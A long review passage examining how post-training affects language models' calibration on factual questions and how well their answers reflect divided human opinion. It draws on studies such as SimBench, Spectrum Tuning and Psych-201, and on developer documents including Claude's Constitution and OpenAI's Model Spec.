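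The paper's abstract states that GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable, but ECE fell under both, and only DPO lowered AUROC. The paper attributes the lower ECE to higher accuracy, since a model that stays almost certain is less overconfident if it is right more often. The starting model had already gone through GRPO, so the results show that SFT repaired its calibration much better than further GRPO or DPO did, but not that either method caused the original damage.

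The two tables show that SFT quadrupled confident errors in Tülu 3 but nearly eliminated miscalibration in Qwen3-4B. The training data can explain this difference. Log loss fits a model's probabilities to its training examples, and the Qwen examples covered the same seven tasks as the test, including questions about whether the model's own answers were correct. Ordinary SFT examples show an assistant answering helpfully, usually without indicating how often such answers are right.

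The difference affected a system the researchers built to look up documents whenever the model's confidence in a trivia answer fell below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased lookups from 25% of questions to only 31%, because most confidences were close to 0% or 100%. After SFT, the same change raised lookups from 2% to 84%, so a developer could use the threshold to set how cautious the system was.

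Part of the apparent damage may come from the chat template, the formatting that marks which text is the user's and which is the assistant's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense tested their post-trained models without the template and still found an average ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.22 with it and 0.06 for the base models. Most of the miscalibration was therefore in the models' parameters. Huang and colleagues draw the same conclusion from their own test, but their counts support it less well. Llama 3 8B made 18 confident errors as a base model. After post-training, it made 637 with the template and 108 without it. Removing the template eliminated about 85% of the increase in that model and about half of the increase in Mistral-7B.

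### Studies in which calibration survived

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that RLHF did not significantly harm the calibration of a LLaMA-7B model that had already gone through SFT, even after three passes through the data. SFT generally worsened calibration. On MMLU, however, one pass through conversations written by volunteers improved it, perhaps because the model had learned to follow the instructions. Further passes then made it worse. Training on a more uniform dataset generated by a GPT model harmed calibration more.

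This RLHF was fairly light. Zhu and colleagues used LoRA, which keeps the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. LoRA also limited the damage in their SFT experiments. If overconfidence depends on how far training moves a model from its starting point, calibration could survive a light round of RLHF but not a commercial developer's longer training. The experiment also used GPT-4 rather than people to rank the responses that trained the reward model.

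*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) provides some contrary evidence from models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning improved their calibration on more datasets than it worsened. However, the LLaVA models tested build on Vicuna, a language model already fine-tuned for chat, so even the versions before this fine-tuning were not base models. Those versions also had little training in answering questions about images, and learning a task can improve calibration on it.

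### Asking the model how sure it is

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence post-trained models stated was often better calibrated than the confidence implied by their sampled answers. They sampled ten answers to each question and took the share of the most common one as the model's probability. They also asked the model for its best guess and the chance that the guess was right. On TriviaQA, GPT-4's expected calibration error was 0.078 with sampling and 0.024 with stated confidence. On science exam questions the improvement was smaller, from 0.219 to 0.201, but asking for four guesses with a probability for each reduced the error to 0.056.

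Stated confidence wasn't always better than sampling, and for Claude 1 it was worse on the science questions. For Llama 2 70B Chat on TriviaQA, it cut the ECE from 0.151 to 0.071 but raised the Brier loss after temperature scaling from 0.156 to 0.186. The stated percentages were closer to the model's success rate on average but separated right answers from wrong ones less well.

These results are consistent with the GPT-4 plot. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of measuring confidence in the same post-trained models, and they also report that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of Llama 70B's token probabilities. Their results suggest that some information about the model's uncertainty remains after post-training, even if its choice of answer no longer reflects it.

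Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared stated confidence before and after post-training, and found that its calibration worsened in all six pairs. Average ECE for stated percentages rose from 0.39 to 0.61. These figures look far worse than Tian and colleagues' because the first team asked about all four options in each question, three of them wrong. A model that was 100% confident in every option would have an ECE of 0.75. Tian and colleagues asked only about the model's best guess, which is right much more often than the average option.

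The same study found that post-trained models stated more confidence in an answer that appeared as their own than in an identical answer from the user, by an average of 18 percentage points. People may have good reason to trust an answer they remember working out, but the models had not worked out these answers. The researchers had written them into the model's side of the conversation, so the models' stated confidence depended partly on who appeared to have given the answer.

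Question difficulty also has a large effect on measured calibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, asked GPT-4o to answer questions and state its confidence. It was right on 90% of TriviaQA questions, with an ECE of 0.071, but on only 35% of questions in the harder SimpleQA set, with an ECE of 0.450. When Chhikara offered four possible answers to the SimpleQA questions, accuracy rose to 73% and ECE fell to 0.037. A model with the original accuracies of 90% and 35% that always stated 85% confidence would have an ECE of about 0.05 on TriviaQA and 0.50 on SimpleQA, even though it could not tell when it was wrong. A good result on an easy benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model stayed calibrated after post-training.

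Models also differ in how well their probabilities match their accuracy. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that on US medical exam questions, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when it gave its answers an average probability of 96%. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. A result for small open models may not hold for larger ones, even if they are trained in similar ways.

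### Forecasts that events have settled

Forecasting questions are closer to contested questions, because informed people often disagree about them until the outcome is known. Early tests of GPT-4 on such questions found a different problem from the one on trivia. *are language models good at making predictions*, a 2023 blog post, compared GPT-4's forecasts with the outcomes of questions on Manifold, a prediction market. GPT-4 did better on politics than on science or technology, even after adjustment for question difficulty. A comment on the post quotes another study in which GPT-4 had an average Brier loss of 0.20, compared with 0.07 for human forecasters. Always answering 50% would give 0.25. Another reader noted that GPT-4's forecasts in that study clustered around 60%. Forecasts like these are too similar to one another to be useful, which is a problem of low resolution more than overconfidence.

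These results are three years old, so they are poor evidence about current models. They also can't show what post-training did, because they cover only the released version of GPT-4. A comparison with its base version would need care over how researchers get forecasts from the model. Log loss encourages a base model to predict text accurately, including written forecasts such as "70%". If the forecasters whose writing it learned from were overconfident or rounded to the nearest 10%, its percentages would tend to have the same faults. Researchers could instead have the model continue a news story many times and count how often the event happens, but journalists don't write about all outcomes equally often, which could skew the count.

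Post-training can also teach a model about recent events. Another reader of the blog post mentioned reports that GPT-4 sometimes knew of major events that happened after its official cutoff, presumably from RLHF. Such a model could seem to forecast better than its base version because it had newer information. The safest test would use questions that were still open when both versions answered.

The test would also need enough questions. Suppose events happen 70% of the time, the base model correctly forecasts 70%, and the post-trained model forecasts 90%. The post-trained model's expected Brier loss would be 0.04 higher, and researchers would need about 84 independent events for that difference to reach two standard errors. Detecting a smaller change in confidence would take many more events.

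### What an answer key can reveal about divided opinion

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense distinguish epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain however much the model knew. On tests with an answer key, uncertainty mostly comes from missing knowledge, so a model that learns who directed a film should become more confident in its answer. But a model that learns more about Americans' views on changing the clocks should move closer to the 50/30/20 split, which may require spreading its probability more evenly across the answers.

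Trivia calibration and opinion spread can therefore change separately, and there is some evidence that they did in the Tülu 3 models. Confident errors in the 8-billion-parameter version increased during SFT, DPO and RLVR, while in Ziaei's test of the 70-billion-parameter version, nearly all of the loss of opinion spread came during SFT. This is only a hint, because the model sizes and readouts differed. Running both tests on the same models would be much more informative.

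The two effects could still share a cause. If post-training teaches a model to concentrate its probability on one option letter whatever the question, the model will become overconfident on MMLU and too narrow on opinion surveys. Researchers could check this by finding the temperature that best corrects a model's probabilities on MMLU and the one that brings its survey answers closest to people's. If the two temperatures were similar within each of many models, that would suggest a common cause. If they differed widely, calibration on factual questions would be a poor guide to how much of the spread of opinion a model had lost.

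## Effects on questions where people disagree

On contested questions, base models usually match people's answers better than their post-trained versions do, as long as researchers extract answers from both in the same way. When post-trained models state percentages instead, the larger ones often do better than base models overall but still tend to do worse where people are most divided. The published correlations are weaker evidence than they appear to be that post-training caused this problem.

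### Token probabilities before and after post-training

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested the base and post-trained versions of three open models. In one experiment, they gave each model a description of the setting and a question, with no examples. They rescaled the model's probabilities for all valid answers to sum to 1, then calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the true shares. The table gives the base model's divergence first, then the post-trained model's.

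| Task | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in different countries (GlobalOpinionQA) | 0.094 → 0.270 | 0.088 → 0.274 | 0.108 → 0.163 |
| Political statements (Habermas) | 0.147 → 0.436 | 0.127 → 0.434 | 0.155 → 0.242 |
| Interest in books (NYTimes Books) | 0.063 → 0.328 | 0.088 → 0.344 | 0.061 → 0.247 |
| Random draws (Urn) | 0.071 → 0.185 | 0.059 → 0.198 | 0.124 → 0.086 |

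For comparison, a model that always chose standard time on the clock question would have a divergence from the public of 0.31 with base-2 logarithms, or 0.22 with natural ones. The post-trained Gemma and Qwen models are about as far from people on GlobalOpinionQA as expected for models that nearly always pick a single answer. Sorensen and colleagues also attribute the result largely to low-entropy distributions.

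With three more datasets included, the divergence rose in 20 of 21 comparisons. The paper states that post-training worsened results on every task, but the Llama model improved on the random-draw task. This exception matters little here because the task is synthetic and involves no human opinions.

The base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the post-trained models put more than 90% there. Rescaling hides this difference, so a base model may have a good spread among its valid answers and still often fail to give one.

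In another experiment, the models saw some of a person's earlier answers and had to predict the next one. The researchers tried each post-trained model with three prompt formats and kept its best result. These are the figures for the World Values Survey, again before and after post-training:

| Model | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 42.1% → 40.4% | 1.50 → 4.10 | 0.015 → 0.223 |
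| Qwen3 14B | 41.1% → 40.6% | 1.74 → 4.35 | 0.020 → 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.6% → 39.4% | 1.57 → 1.76 | 0.012 → 0.024 |

Accuracy fell by about two points at most, so a researcher who checked only the top answer would have noticed little. The log loss shows much more damage. A loss of 1.50 means the model typically assigned a probability of 22% to the answer the person gave, and a loss of 4.10 means it typically assigned less than 2%.

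Calibration worsened on all five datasets for both Gemma and Qwen. For Llama, it worsened only on the World Values Survey and improved on the other four. On a task about choosing flights, for example, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.070 to 0.038. In the tests on questions with an answer key, calibration also worsened least for Llama 3.1, and it worsened most for Gemma 3 4B. The effect on calibration seems to depend heavily on how a developer carries out post-training.

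The decline didn't extend to tasks with a right answer. On eight general benchmarks, again with examples in the prompt, post-training raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. On Spectrum Suite, the researchers' collection of more than 90 tasks where answers vary, it lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Post-trained models can still use examples to work out what a task requires, but they are worse at using them to adapt to a particular person. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that post-training gives models assumptions too strong for a few examples to override, but they did not test this. They also propose a training method, Spectrum Tuning, to reverse the decline.

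### Consensus and disagreement in SimBench

*SimBench* tests how well models predict the answers of whole groups. It combines 20 datasets, including surveys from Africa, Europe and Latin America, moral dilemmas, gambles and ratings of jokes, and its creators tested 45 models. For a single question, the score is

S = 100 × (1 − TV(P, Q) / TV(P, U))

where TV is total variation distance, P is the human distribution, Q is the model's and U is a uniform guess. On the clock question, the 90/7/3 model is 0.400 from the public and a uniform guess is 0.167 away, so the model scores −140.

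This formula is undefined when people split exactly evenly, because the denominator is then 0. The researchers therefore divide by the distance between people's answers and a uniform guess, averaged over the whole dataset. A uniform guess still scores 0 on average, but not necessarily on each question. With an average distance of 0.335, the figure for the benchmark's main part, a uniform guess would score 50 on the clock question and −84 on a question that people split 95/4/1.

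The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten of the 45 models scored below 0. For 13 pairs of models, the researchers subtracted the base model's score from the post-trained model's and grouped the questions by the normalized entropy of people's answers. Post-training added up to 40 points on questions where people nearly agreed. The gain shrank as disagreement grew, reached 0 at an entropy of about 0.8, and became a loss above that. The correlation between entropy and gain was −0.942.

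This strong correlation is between averages over groups of questions, and individual questions follow the pattern much more loosely. In a regression on more than 200,000 individual results, the dataset, the model and the entropy of people's answers together explained only 17% of the variation in distance.

Part of the pattern would appear even if the base models' answers were unrelated to people's. Suppose a base model always answers 50/50 on questions with two options, and its post-trained version is 25 points off on every question. Where people split 95/5, the base model is 45 points off, so post-training seems to help. Where they split 50/50, the base model is exactly right, so post-training seems to do harm, even though the post-trained model is no worse on these questions than on any others. The two models tie where people split 75/25, which is a normalized entropy of 0.81.

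Real base models aren't quite that flat, but the best of them scored only 15.9, so on average they were little closer to people than a uniform guess. In the regression, the distance between people and the base models falls by 0.25 as the entropy of people's answers rises from 0 to 1. For a uniform guess on yes/no questions, it would fall by 0.50, so flatness could account for all of the base models' improvement.

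It can't explain the post-trained models' results. Their distance from people rises by 0.10 over the same range, so they really are less accurate on divided questions. This increase is the more convincing part of the finding, although it makes up less than a third of the difference between the two slopes.

### Separating post-training from the readout

Even this part of the result doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because *SimBench* used token probabilities for base models and verbalized distributions for post-trained ones. The researchers chose this after testing both methods on several post-trained models. Verbalized distributions scored higher every time, and token probabilities often scored far below 0. If *SimBench* had used token probabilities for all models, post-training would therefore have looked much more harmful, as it did in the experiments by Sorensen and colleagues.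 Much of the average gain in *SimBench* probably comes from using different methods for the two kinds of model.

The same problem affects the mediation analysis in *SimBench*, a statistical method for dividing an effect into parts. The researchers wanted to know how much of post-training's effect on the score came from lower entropy in the models' predictions. They fitted two equations:

M = aX + controls

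S = c′X + bM + controls

X is 1 for a post-trained model and 0 for a base model, M is the normalized entropy of the model's prediction, and S is its score. The controls are the entropy of people's answers, the dataset and the model family. Post-trained models' predictions had 0.11 lower entropy than base models' (a), and each one-unit increase in entropy was associated with a 15.6-point higher score (b). Multiplying the unrounded figures gives an indirect effect of −1.74 points. The direct effect (c′) was +6.46 points, so the total effect was +4.72 points.

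The researchers suggest that the direct effect reflects better instruction-following. But X also records the readout, so the 6.46 points and the −1.74 both combine the effects of post-training and the switch of readout, and the equations can't separate them. If the researchers had read token probabilities from both kinds of model, entropy would probably have fallen much more.

The second equation also gives extra entropy the same value on every question, even though a flatter prediction helps when people are divided and hurts when they agree. The 15.6 points are an average over this mix of questions, so a survey with more consensus could give a smaller or even negative figure.

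One comparison in *SimBench* holds the readout fixed. *SimBench* tested the OLMo 2 models at each stage of post-training and used verbalized distributions for every stage after the base model.

| Version | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (token probabilities) | 2.6 | 13.8 | 15.9 |
| After SFT (verbalized) | −11.4 | −20.5 | 11.3 |
| After DPO (verbalized) | −19.6 | 9.4 | 19.8 |
| After RLVR (verbalized) | −21.4 | 9.6 | 18.3 |

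When the OLMo models stated percentages, DPO raised the score by 30 points in the 13B model and 8.5 in the 32B model but lowered it by 8 in the smallest. RLVR changed it by less than two points in every case. RLVR also made little difference to opinion spread in Ziaei's test of Tülu 3, where the models answered as individual respondents. Because the OLMo scores are for stated percentages, the gains from DPO don't show that the models' own answers became more varied.

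### Human choices in psychology experiments

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested models on Psych-201, a dataset of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychology experiments. Each record is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions and every choice. In one experiment, participants pressed a key to say whether items such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" were real English words. The models read the transcript and assigned a probability to each response the person made, and these predictions were scored by log loss.

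Post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families almost always had a higher loss than their base models. The average Cohen's d (the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.11 for ordinary assistants, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images. By convention, even 0.2 is a small effect. The evidence is strong mainly because the direction is consistent. The researchers prompted the models without a chat template, but adding one made the post-trained models do worse.

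The difference has grown with each generation of Qwen models. For ordinary assistants, d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models also improved, so newer assistants aren't necessarily worse at predicting people in absolute terms, but post-training seems to be removing a growing share of what the base models can do. The evidence for this trend comes from a single developer's models.

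Binz and colleagues also tested whether the post-trained models' loss was higher only because they had become more deterministic. On the experiments with a fixed set of options, the models' accuracy was lower too. Greater certainty alone would not explain this, because it would leave their top answers unchanged.

Post-training must therefore have changed which answers the models ranked first, and raising the temperature can't reverse that. The test doesn't show how much of the higher loss came from wrong rankings and how much from excess certainty. Fitting a temperature to each post-trained model would help separate the two.

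It is unclear how far this applies to contested questions. Psych-201 includes moral dilemmas and economic games, but most of its experiments concern learning, gambling, memory or language. The word test has a correct answer, and people differ mainly because some make mistakes. A model trained to be right will predict those mistakes badly. The largest gaps were in reasoning and language experiments, and Binz and colleagues suggest that training models to reason correctly removes the human biases that base models pick up from text. Losing those biases would matter to someone simulating people, but it is different from losing a minority opinion.

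The researchers also added each participant's age, gender, nationality and other details to the prompt. This hardly changed how well the models predicted individuals' answers (d between −0.02 and 0.02). These details may still help models reproduce the answers of a whole population, which this test didn't measure.

### Reasoning models and divided annotators

Reasoning models might do better, since they can consider several points of view before answering. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using hate speech, emotions in online posts, and preferences between chatbot replies. The models had to predict what share of annotators chose each label. The researchers compared models they classed as RLVR-trained, which reason at length by default, to RLHF-trained models, which they tested with and without an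 instruction to reason step by step. The models came in five sizes, from 8 to 671 billion parameters.

The evaluation used 1,000 random items from each dataset and a set of 200 on which annotators were closely divided. The RLVR models beat their RLHF counterparts in 62% of matched comparisons on the random items, but in only 18% on the divided items. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual shares across the five model sizes and five datasets.

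| Model and prompt | Random items | Divided items |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF, no reasoning | 0.254 | 0.260 |
| RLHF, step-by-step reasoning | 0.235 | 0.211 |
| RLVR | 0.228 | 0.246 |
| RLHF, no reasoning, with examples | 0.263 | 0.243 |
| RLHF, step-by-step reasoning, with examples | 0.243 | 0.238 |
| RLVR, with examples | 0.233 | 0.264 |

The RLVR models were closest to people on random items in both halves of the table. On divided items, they did worse than RLHF models that reasoned step by step. Without examples, they did better than RLHF models that didn't reason, on average and in four of the five datasets. Reasoning itself therefore doesn't seem to be the cause.

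The divided items are also an awkward test, because a model can score well on them by predicting even splits, whether or not it recognizes that an item is controversial. Ni and colleagues chose items on which between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view. A model that always predicted 50% would be at most 0.167 away from the annotators on any of them, which is better than every average in the table.

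Choosing items by how people answered makes even accurate forecasts look overconfident. If four annotators judge a post on which the wider population splits 80/20, they have a 15% chance of splitting two to two. The post then counts as a divided item, and a model that correctly predicted 80% will seem 30 points off. The random items avoid this problem, and the RLVR models did relatively well on them.

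Ni and colleagues also measured whether the models predicted more disagreement on items where annotators disagreed more. A model that always predicts 50% would get no credit on this measure. Without examples, the average correlation was 0.24 for both the RLVR models and the RLHF models that reasoned step by step. The RLVR models seem to have identified controversial items about as well as the others, but predicted too lopsided a split on them.

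The paper suggests a possible reason, based on a reading of 40 items on which DeepSeek's R1 and V3 models gave different predictions. In 85% of them, R1, the reasoning model, treated annotators as if they would all apply the written guidelines in the same way, while V3 accounted for how people from different backgrounds might react.

The label "RLVR" is imprecise here. Of the five reasoning models, only R1 went through the reinforcement learning, and the other four learned by imitating R1's written output. The RLHF group also includes a Tülu 3.1 model, from the family for which researchers coined the term RLVR. The results show how models that reason in R1's style behave, but they can't isolate the effect of RLVR. They also can't show the effect of post-training as a whole, because the study includes no base models.

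*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 18 Swiss candidates, 6 German parties and 21 American voters. Each model wrote a short argument, then answered a policy question, and earned a reward if its answer matched the one given by that person or party. The researchers tested the models on new questions using macro-F1, which averages the scores for each type of answer so that common answers don't dominate.

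Adding this reinforcement learning to SFT improved the score in eight of nine comparisons. For the largest model, Magistral 24B, the score rose from 67.6 to 70.7 on the Swiss data and from 39.2 to 45.4 on the American data. The SFT versions had also learned to write an argument first, so the gain reflects the extra training more than the reasoning.

The two studies mostly measure different things. In Berdoz and colleagues' study, the only right answer to each question is the one a particular person gave, so a model can get a perfect score without expressing any uncertainty. Ni and colleagues asked each model to predict how a group divides. A person's answer can work as a verifiable reward, but rewarding a model for matching it doesn't teach the model how many other people would disagree.

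A panel of individually trained models could still reproduce the division of opinion if each one were accurate. But in the Swiss data, the models of right-wing candidates were on average further left than the candidates, and the models of left-wing and centrist candidates were further right, so a parliament simulated with them would look less polarized than the real one. On the American data, the models were also worst at predicting when someone would give a neutral answer.

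*SimBench* scores models on how well they state a population's views. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 40.8 without extended reasoning and 39.5 with it. DeepSeek's R1 scored 34.5, compared with 32.9 for a version of V3. These differences are small next to the gaps between models, so training or prompting a model to reason doesn't seem to have a large effect in either direction.

### How the results fit together

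Sorensen and colleagues and Binz and colleagues each used the same readout before and after post-training, and both found that post-training made models fit people's answers less well. *SimBench* found that post-training improved the fit on average, but its test of readouts suggests that this gain would disappear if researchers read token probabilities from both base and post-trained models. These results are compatible if post-training damages the spread of a model's own answers more than its ability to describe the spread of people's answers.

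The studies disagree more about what kind of damage this is. Sorensen and colleagues mostly blame concentrated distributions, which a higher temperature could partly repair. Binz and colleagues also found wrong rankings. Both could be right, since Sorensen's main evidence comes from surveys and similar questions and Binz's comes from laboratory tasks. On the World Values Survey, accuracy barely fell while log loss nearly tripled in Gemma, which suggests that excess certainty is the larger problem for opinions.

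| Evidence | Same readout before and after | Mostly about opinions | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorensen and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Post-training moves answers away from people's |
| *SimBench* | No | Partly | Gains on consensus, losses on divided questions |
| Binz and colleagues | Yes | No | A small, consistent loss of fit |
| Ni and colleagues | No base models | Judgements of text | R1-style models predict splits that are too lopsided |

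### Closed models without public base versions

The clearest evidence comes from open models with 8 to about 70 billion parameters, because researchers can download both the base and post-trained versions. Developers of the leading commercial models rarely release the base version, so outsiders can't measure what post-training changed. *SimBench* includes several closed models, but only their post-trained versions.

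Those models estimate public opinion fairly well. The percentages Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated were on average 0.191 from people's answers, compared with 0.283 for the best open base model and 0.348 for a uniform guess. But stating percentages accurately doesn't show that post-training preserved the spread in Claude's own answers, and its base model might have been closer still. The result is also from 2025, and Anthropic has released several generations of models since.

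Some evidence suggests that closed models show the same kind of loss. OpenAI's plot showed that GPT-4 was less well calibrated after post-training. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to play one survey respondent, it often gave the same answer every time. If the trend in Qwen models holds for other models, newer ones could be more affected.

The size of the loss is much harder to predict. On GlobalOpinionQA, post-training raised the divergence by about 0.18 in Gemma and Qwen but only 0.055 in Llama. Because these three open families differ by a factor of three, their average is a poor guide to a closed model whose training data and methods are secret. The leading models in *SimBench* often did worse than a uniform guess at predicting answers about conspiracy theories, manipulative behaviour and jokes. *SimBench* suggests that safety training may discourage models from representing unusual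 views. But closed models also differ from one another. GPT-4.1 scored 61.9 at predicting answers to a questionnaire about right-wing authoritarianism, far above the other leading models.

Outside researchers can check whether a closed model gives too narrow a range of answers, which may be all a survey researcher needs to know. To find out whether post-training narrowed the range, the developer would have to test both the base model and the post-trained model. The developer could publish the results without releasing the base model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4's calibration.

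## Uncertainty expressed in written answers

Most users read a model's prose and never see its probabilities. A model could assign reasonable probabilities to the answers to a contested question and still write a paragraph that misleads readers about how opinion is divided. Researchers can test for this by having someone forecast that division from the paragraph, then scoring the forecast.

### Scoring the reader's forecast

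Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, turned this idea into a definition and a training method. A model writes a text z about some topic. A reader then meets a related question x and uses the text to make a forecast f(x, z), which gives each possible answer a probability. If y is the correct answer, the score is

R = ln f(x, z)_y

This is the log loss with its sign reversed, so higher is better. The model is linguistically calibrated for a reader if that reader's forecasts are calibrated, so the same text can be calibrated for one reader and not another.

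The training had two steps. Band and colleagues first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the topic of a trivia question. A stronger model merged these into one summary that stated confidence in each claim based on how often it appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave Alt-J as the answer and 5% gave Blur, the summary would express roughly those levels of confidence. Fine-tuning on such summaries taught Llama to express in words how its own samples were distributed across different answers.

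The second step was reinforcement learning. Llama wrote a paragraph, and a separate reader model listed the possible answers in it and gave each a probability. The reward was the log of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer. Because this score is strictly proper, Llama scored best when its wording led the reader to the right probabilities.

Readers of the resulting text were much better calibrated than readers of text from a version trained only for factual accuracy, and at least about as accurate. This held for both human and simulated readers on trivia. With simulated readers, the improvement extended to science questions, biomedical questions and biographies of 500 people. Calibration was comparable to GPT-4's, although GPT-4 got far more facts right.

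After the first step alone, the model wrote more accurate biographies than the version trained for factual accuracy. Band and colleagues attribute this to the model's less precise claims. A vague claim such as "He had a profound impact on the sport" is hard to get wrong. The reward in the second step discourages such claims because a reader can't use them to answer a specific question.

These experiments tested answer confidence, but the definition would also cover opinion spread if y were the answer of a randomly chosen survey respondent.

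*Elicitation GPT* (Wu and Hartline, 2024) scores text without asking anyone for a forecast. A language model lists the main points in a set of reference answers and checks whether a new text agrees with each point, disagrees or doesn't address it. A proper scoring rule then grades the result. One of the paper's scoring rules gives "I don't know" a fixed 0.5, and a writer with information can expect more. On students' reviews of one another's homework, the text scores matched the instructor's grades more closely than scores based on the students' numerical ratings did. But the method assumes that a writer either knows the answer or knows nothing, so it can't give credit for correctly describing a 70/30 split.

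### Three answers to the clock question

Suppose a user asks how the United States should set its clocks. One model recommends permanent standard time because it is better for sleep. Another replies that people disagree and that every option has good arguments behind it. A third reports that about 50% of Americans want standard time all year, 30% want daylight saving time all year and 20% want to keep switching. It adds that younger adults split 40/40/20 and older adults 60/20/20. (The age difference is invented, and the two groups are the same size.)

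A reader of each answer then forecasts what a randomly chosen American would prefer.

| Answer | Forecast a reader could draw | Brier loss | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a side | 80/10/10, if the reader assumes most people agree | 0.760 | 1.263 |
| "People disagree" | 33/33/33 | 0.667 | 1.099 |
| Reports the shares | 50/30/20 | 0.620 | 1.030 |
| Reports the shares by age | 40/40/20 or 60/20/20, if the reader knows the person's age | 0.600 | 1.003 |

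The first two forecasts are only guesses about how someone might read the text. A reader who took the recommendation as the model's own view would learn nothing about public opinion and might also forecast 33/33/33. "People disagree" doesn't imply an even split, since it is true whether the public divides 50/30/20 or 95/4/1. Many readers would keep the estimate they started with.

Band and colleagues told their readers to ignore what they already knew, which makes sense for trivia. On a policy question, collecting readers' forecasts before and after they read the answer would be more informative. If an answer like "people disagree" doesn't improve the average forecast score, it gave readers no useful information about how opinion is split.

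The third answer is close to Wagner and Abend's 2025 recommendation that models describe the split. The user can't learn from this answer which arrangement is best, so a useful reply would also explain the arguments for each.

### Turning "likely" into a number

Readers can use "30%" in a forecast more easily than "likely". To score the biographies, Band and colleagues needed a probability for every expression of confidence. They gave Claude 2 a short list of phrases with consensus probabilities from Wallsten's 1990 study of human readers, and let it estimate values for other phrases.

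A consensus value can hide large differences between readers. Suppose a model writes "likely" about events that happen 70% of the time, and half of its readers take the word to mean 55% while the other half take it to mean 85%. The average interpretation is 70%, so the model would appear perfectly calibrated on a test that used this value. But every reader would be 15 points off, and their average Brier loss (in its yes/no form) would be 0.0225 higher than if the model had written "70%".

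Words for quantities cause the same problem on contested questions. "Many Americans want to keep changing the clocks" might suggest 10% to one reader and 40% to another. Most of the confidence statements in Band and colleagues' experiments were fairly unambiguous, often percentages, so their results are weaker evidence about text that relies on words like "many". The experiments also don't establish how closely people's interpretations of ambiguous phrases match a model's.

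### What developers want from their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge its uncertainty where relevant and avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has", which rules out needless hedging as well as overconfidence. It also wants Claude to try to have calibrated uncertainty about ethics, where researchers have no agreed set of correct answers to check it against.

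Claude should by default offer balanced information on political topics and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It should also keep its opinions on issues such as abortion to itself, as most professionals who deal with the public do. This is partly because Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could make opinion more uniform. Businesses that build on Claude can turn off the balanced default, for example to provide one-sided material for debate practice.

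Anthropic also counts deliberately vague answers as dishonest if their purpose is to avoid controversy, and calls them "epistemic cowardice". Claude can still follow the advice to keep quiet about abortion, because the constitution allows it to withhold an opinion as long as it doesn't deceive anyone, for example by pretending to have none. When Claude openly declines to give its view, the user still can't tell what credence it has, just as if it had pretended.

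Under the passage on political topics, a reply should include multiple perspectives but need not include how many people hold each one. A reply could comply by explaining all three clock arrangements fairly, without mentioning that one has more than twice the support of another.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Models should also stay objective by default. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about their preferences, according to 林's *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026).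 OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet the new standard.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The February 2025 version described objectivity as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*). A model presumably needs some idea of how many people hold a viewpoint to decide whether it is significant.

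The rule against guessing at preferences matters for measuring spread. Suppose a model correctly guessed each user's view on the clocks and repeated it back. Across 1,000 representative users, its answers would divide 50/30/20, as the public does, but no user would learn that anyone disagreed. A test of readers' forecasts can reveal this problem, which doesn't show up in pooled answers.

### What even-handedness tests measure

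In November 2025, Anthropic released an open-source test of political even-handedness. Fortune (2025) linked the announcement to the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI". The test uses pairs of prompts that approach an issue from opposing sides. On clock changes, for example, one prompt might ask for an essay in favour of permanent standard time and the other for one in favour of permanent daylight saving time. According to Plushcap, a website that summarizes company blogs, the test grades even-handedness, acknowledgement of opposing perspectives, and refusals.

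Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%, according to *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*. Developers have since replaced all four models. The main grader was a Claude model, so Anthropic checked its grades by having GPT-5 assess a sample of 250 prompts.

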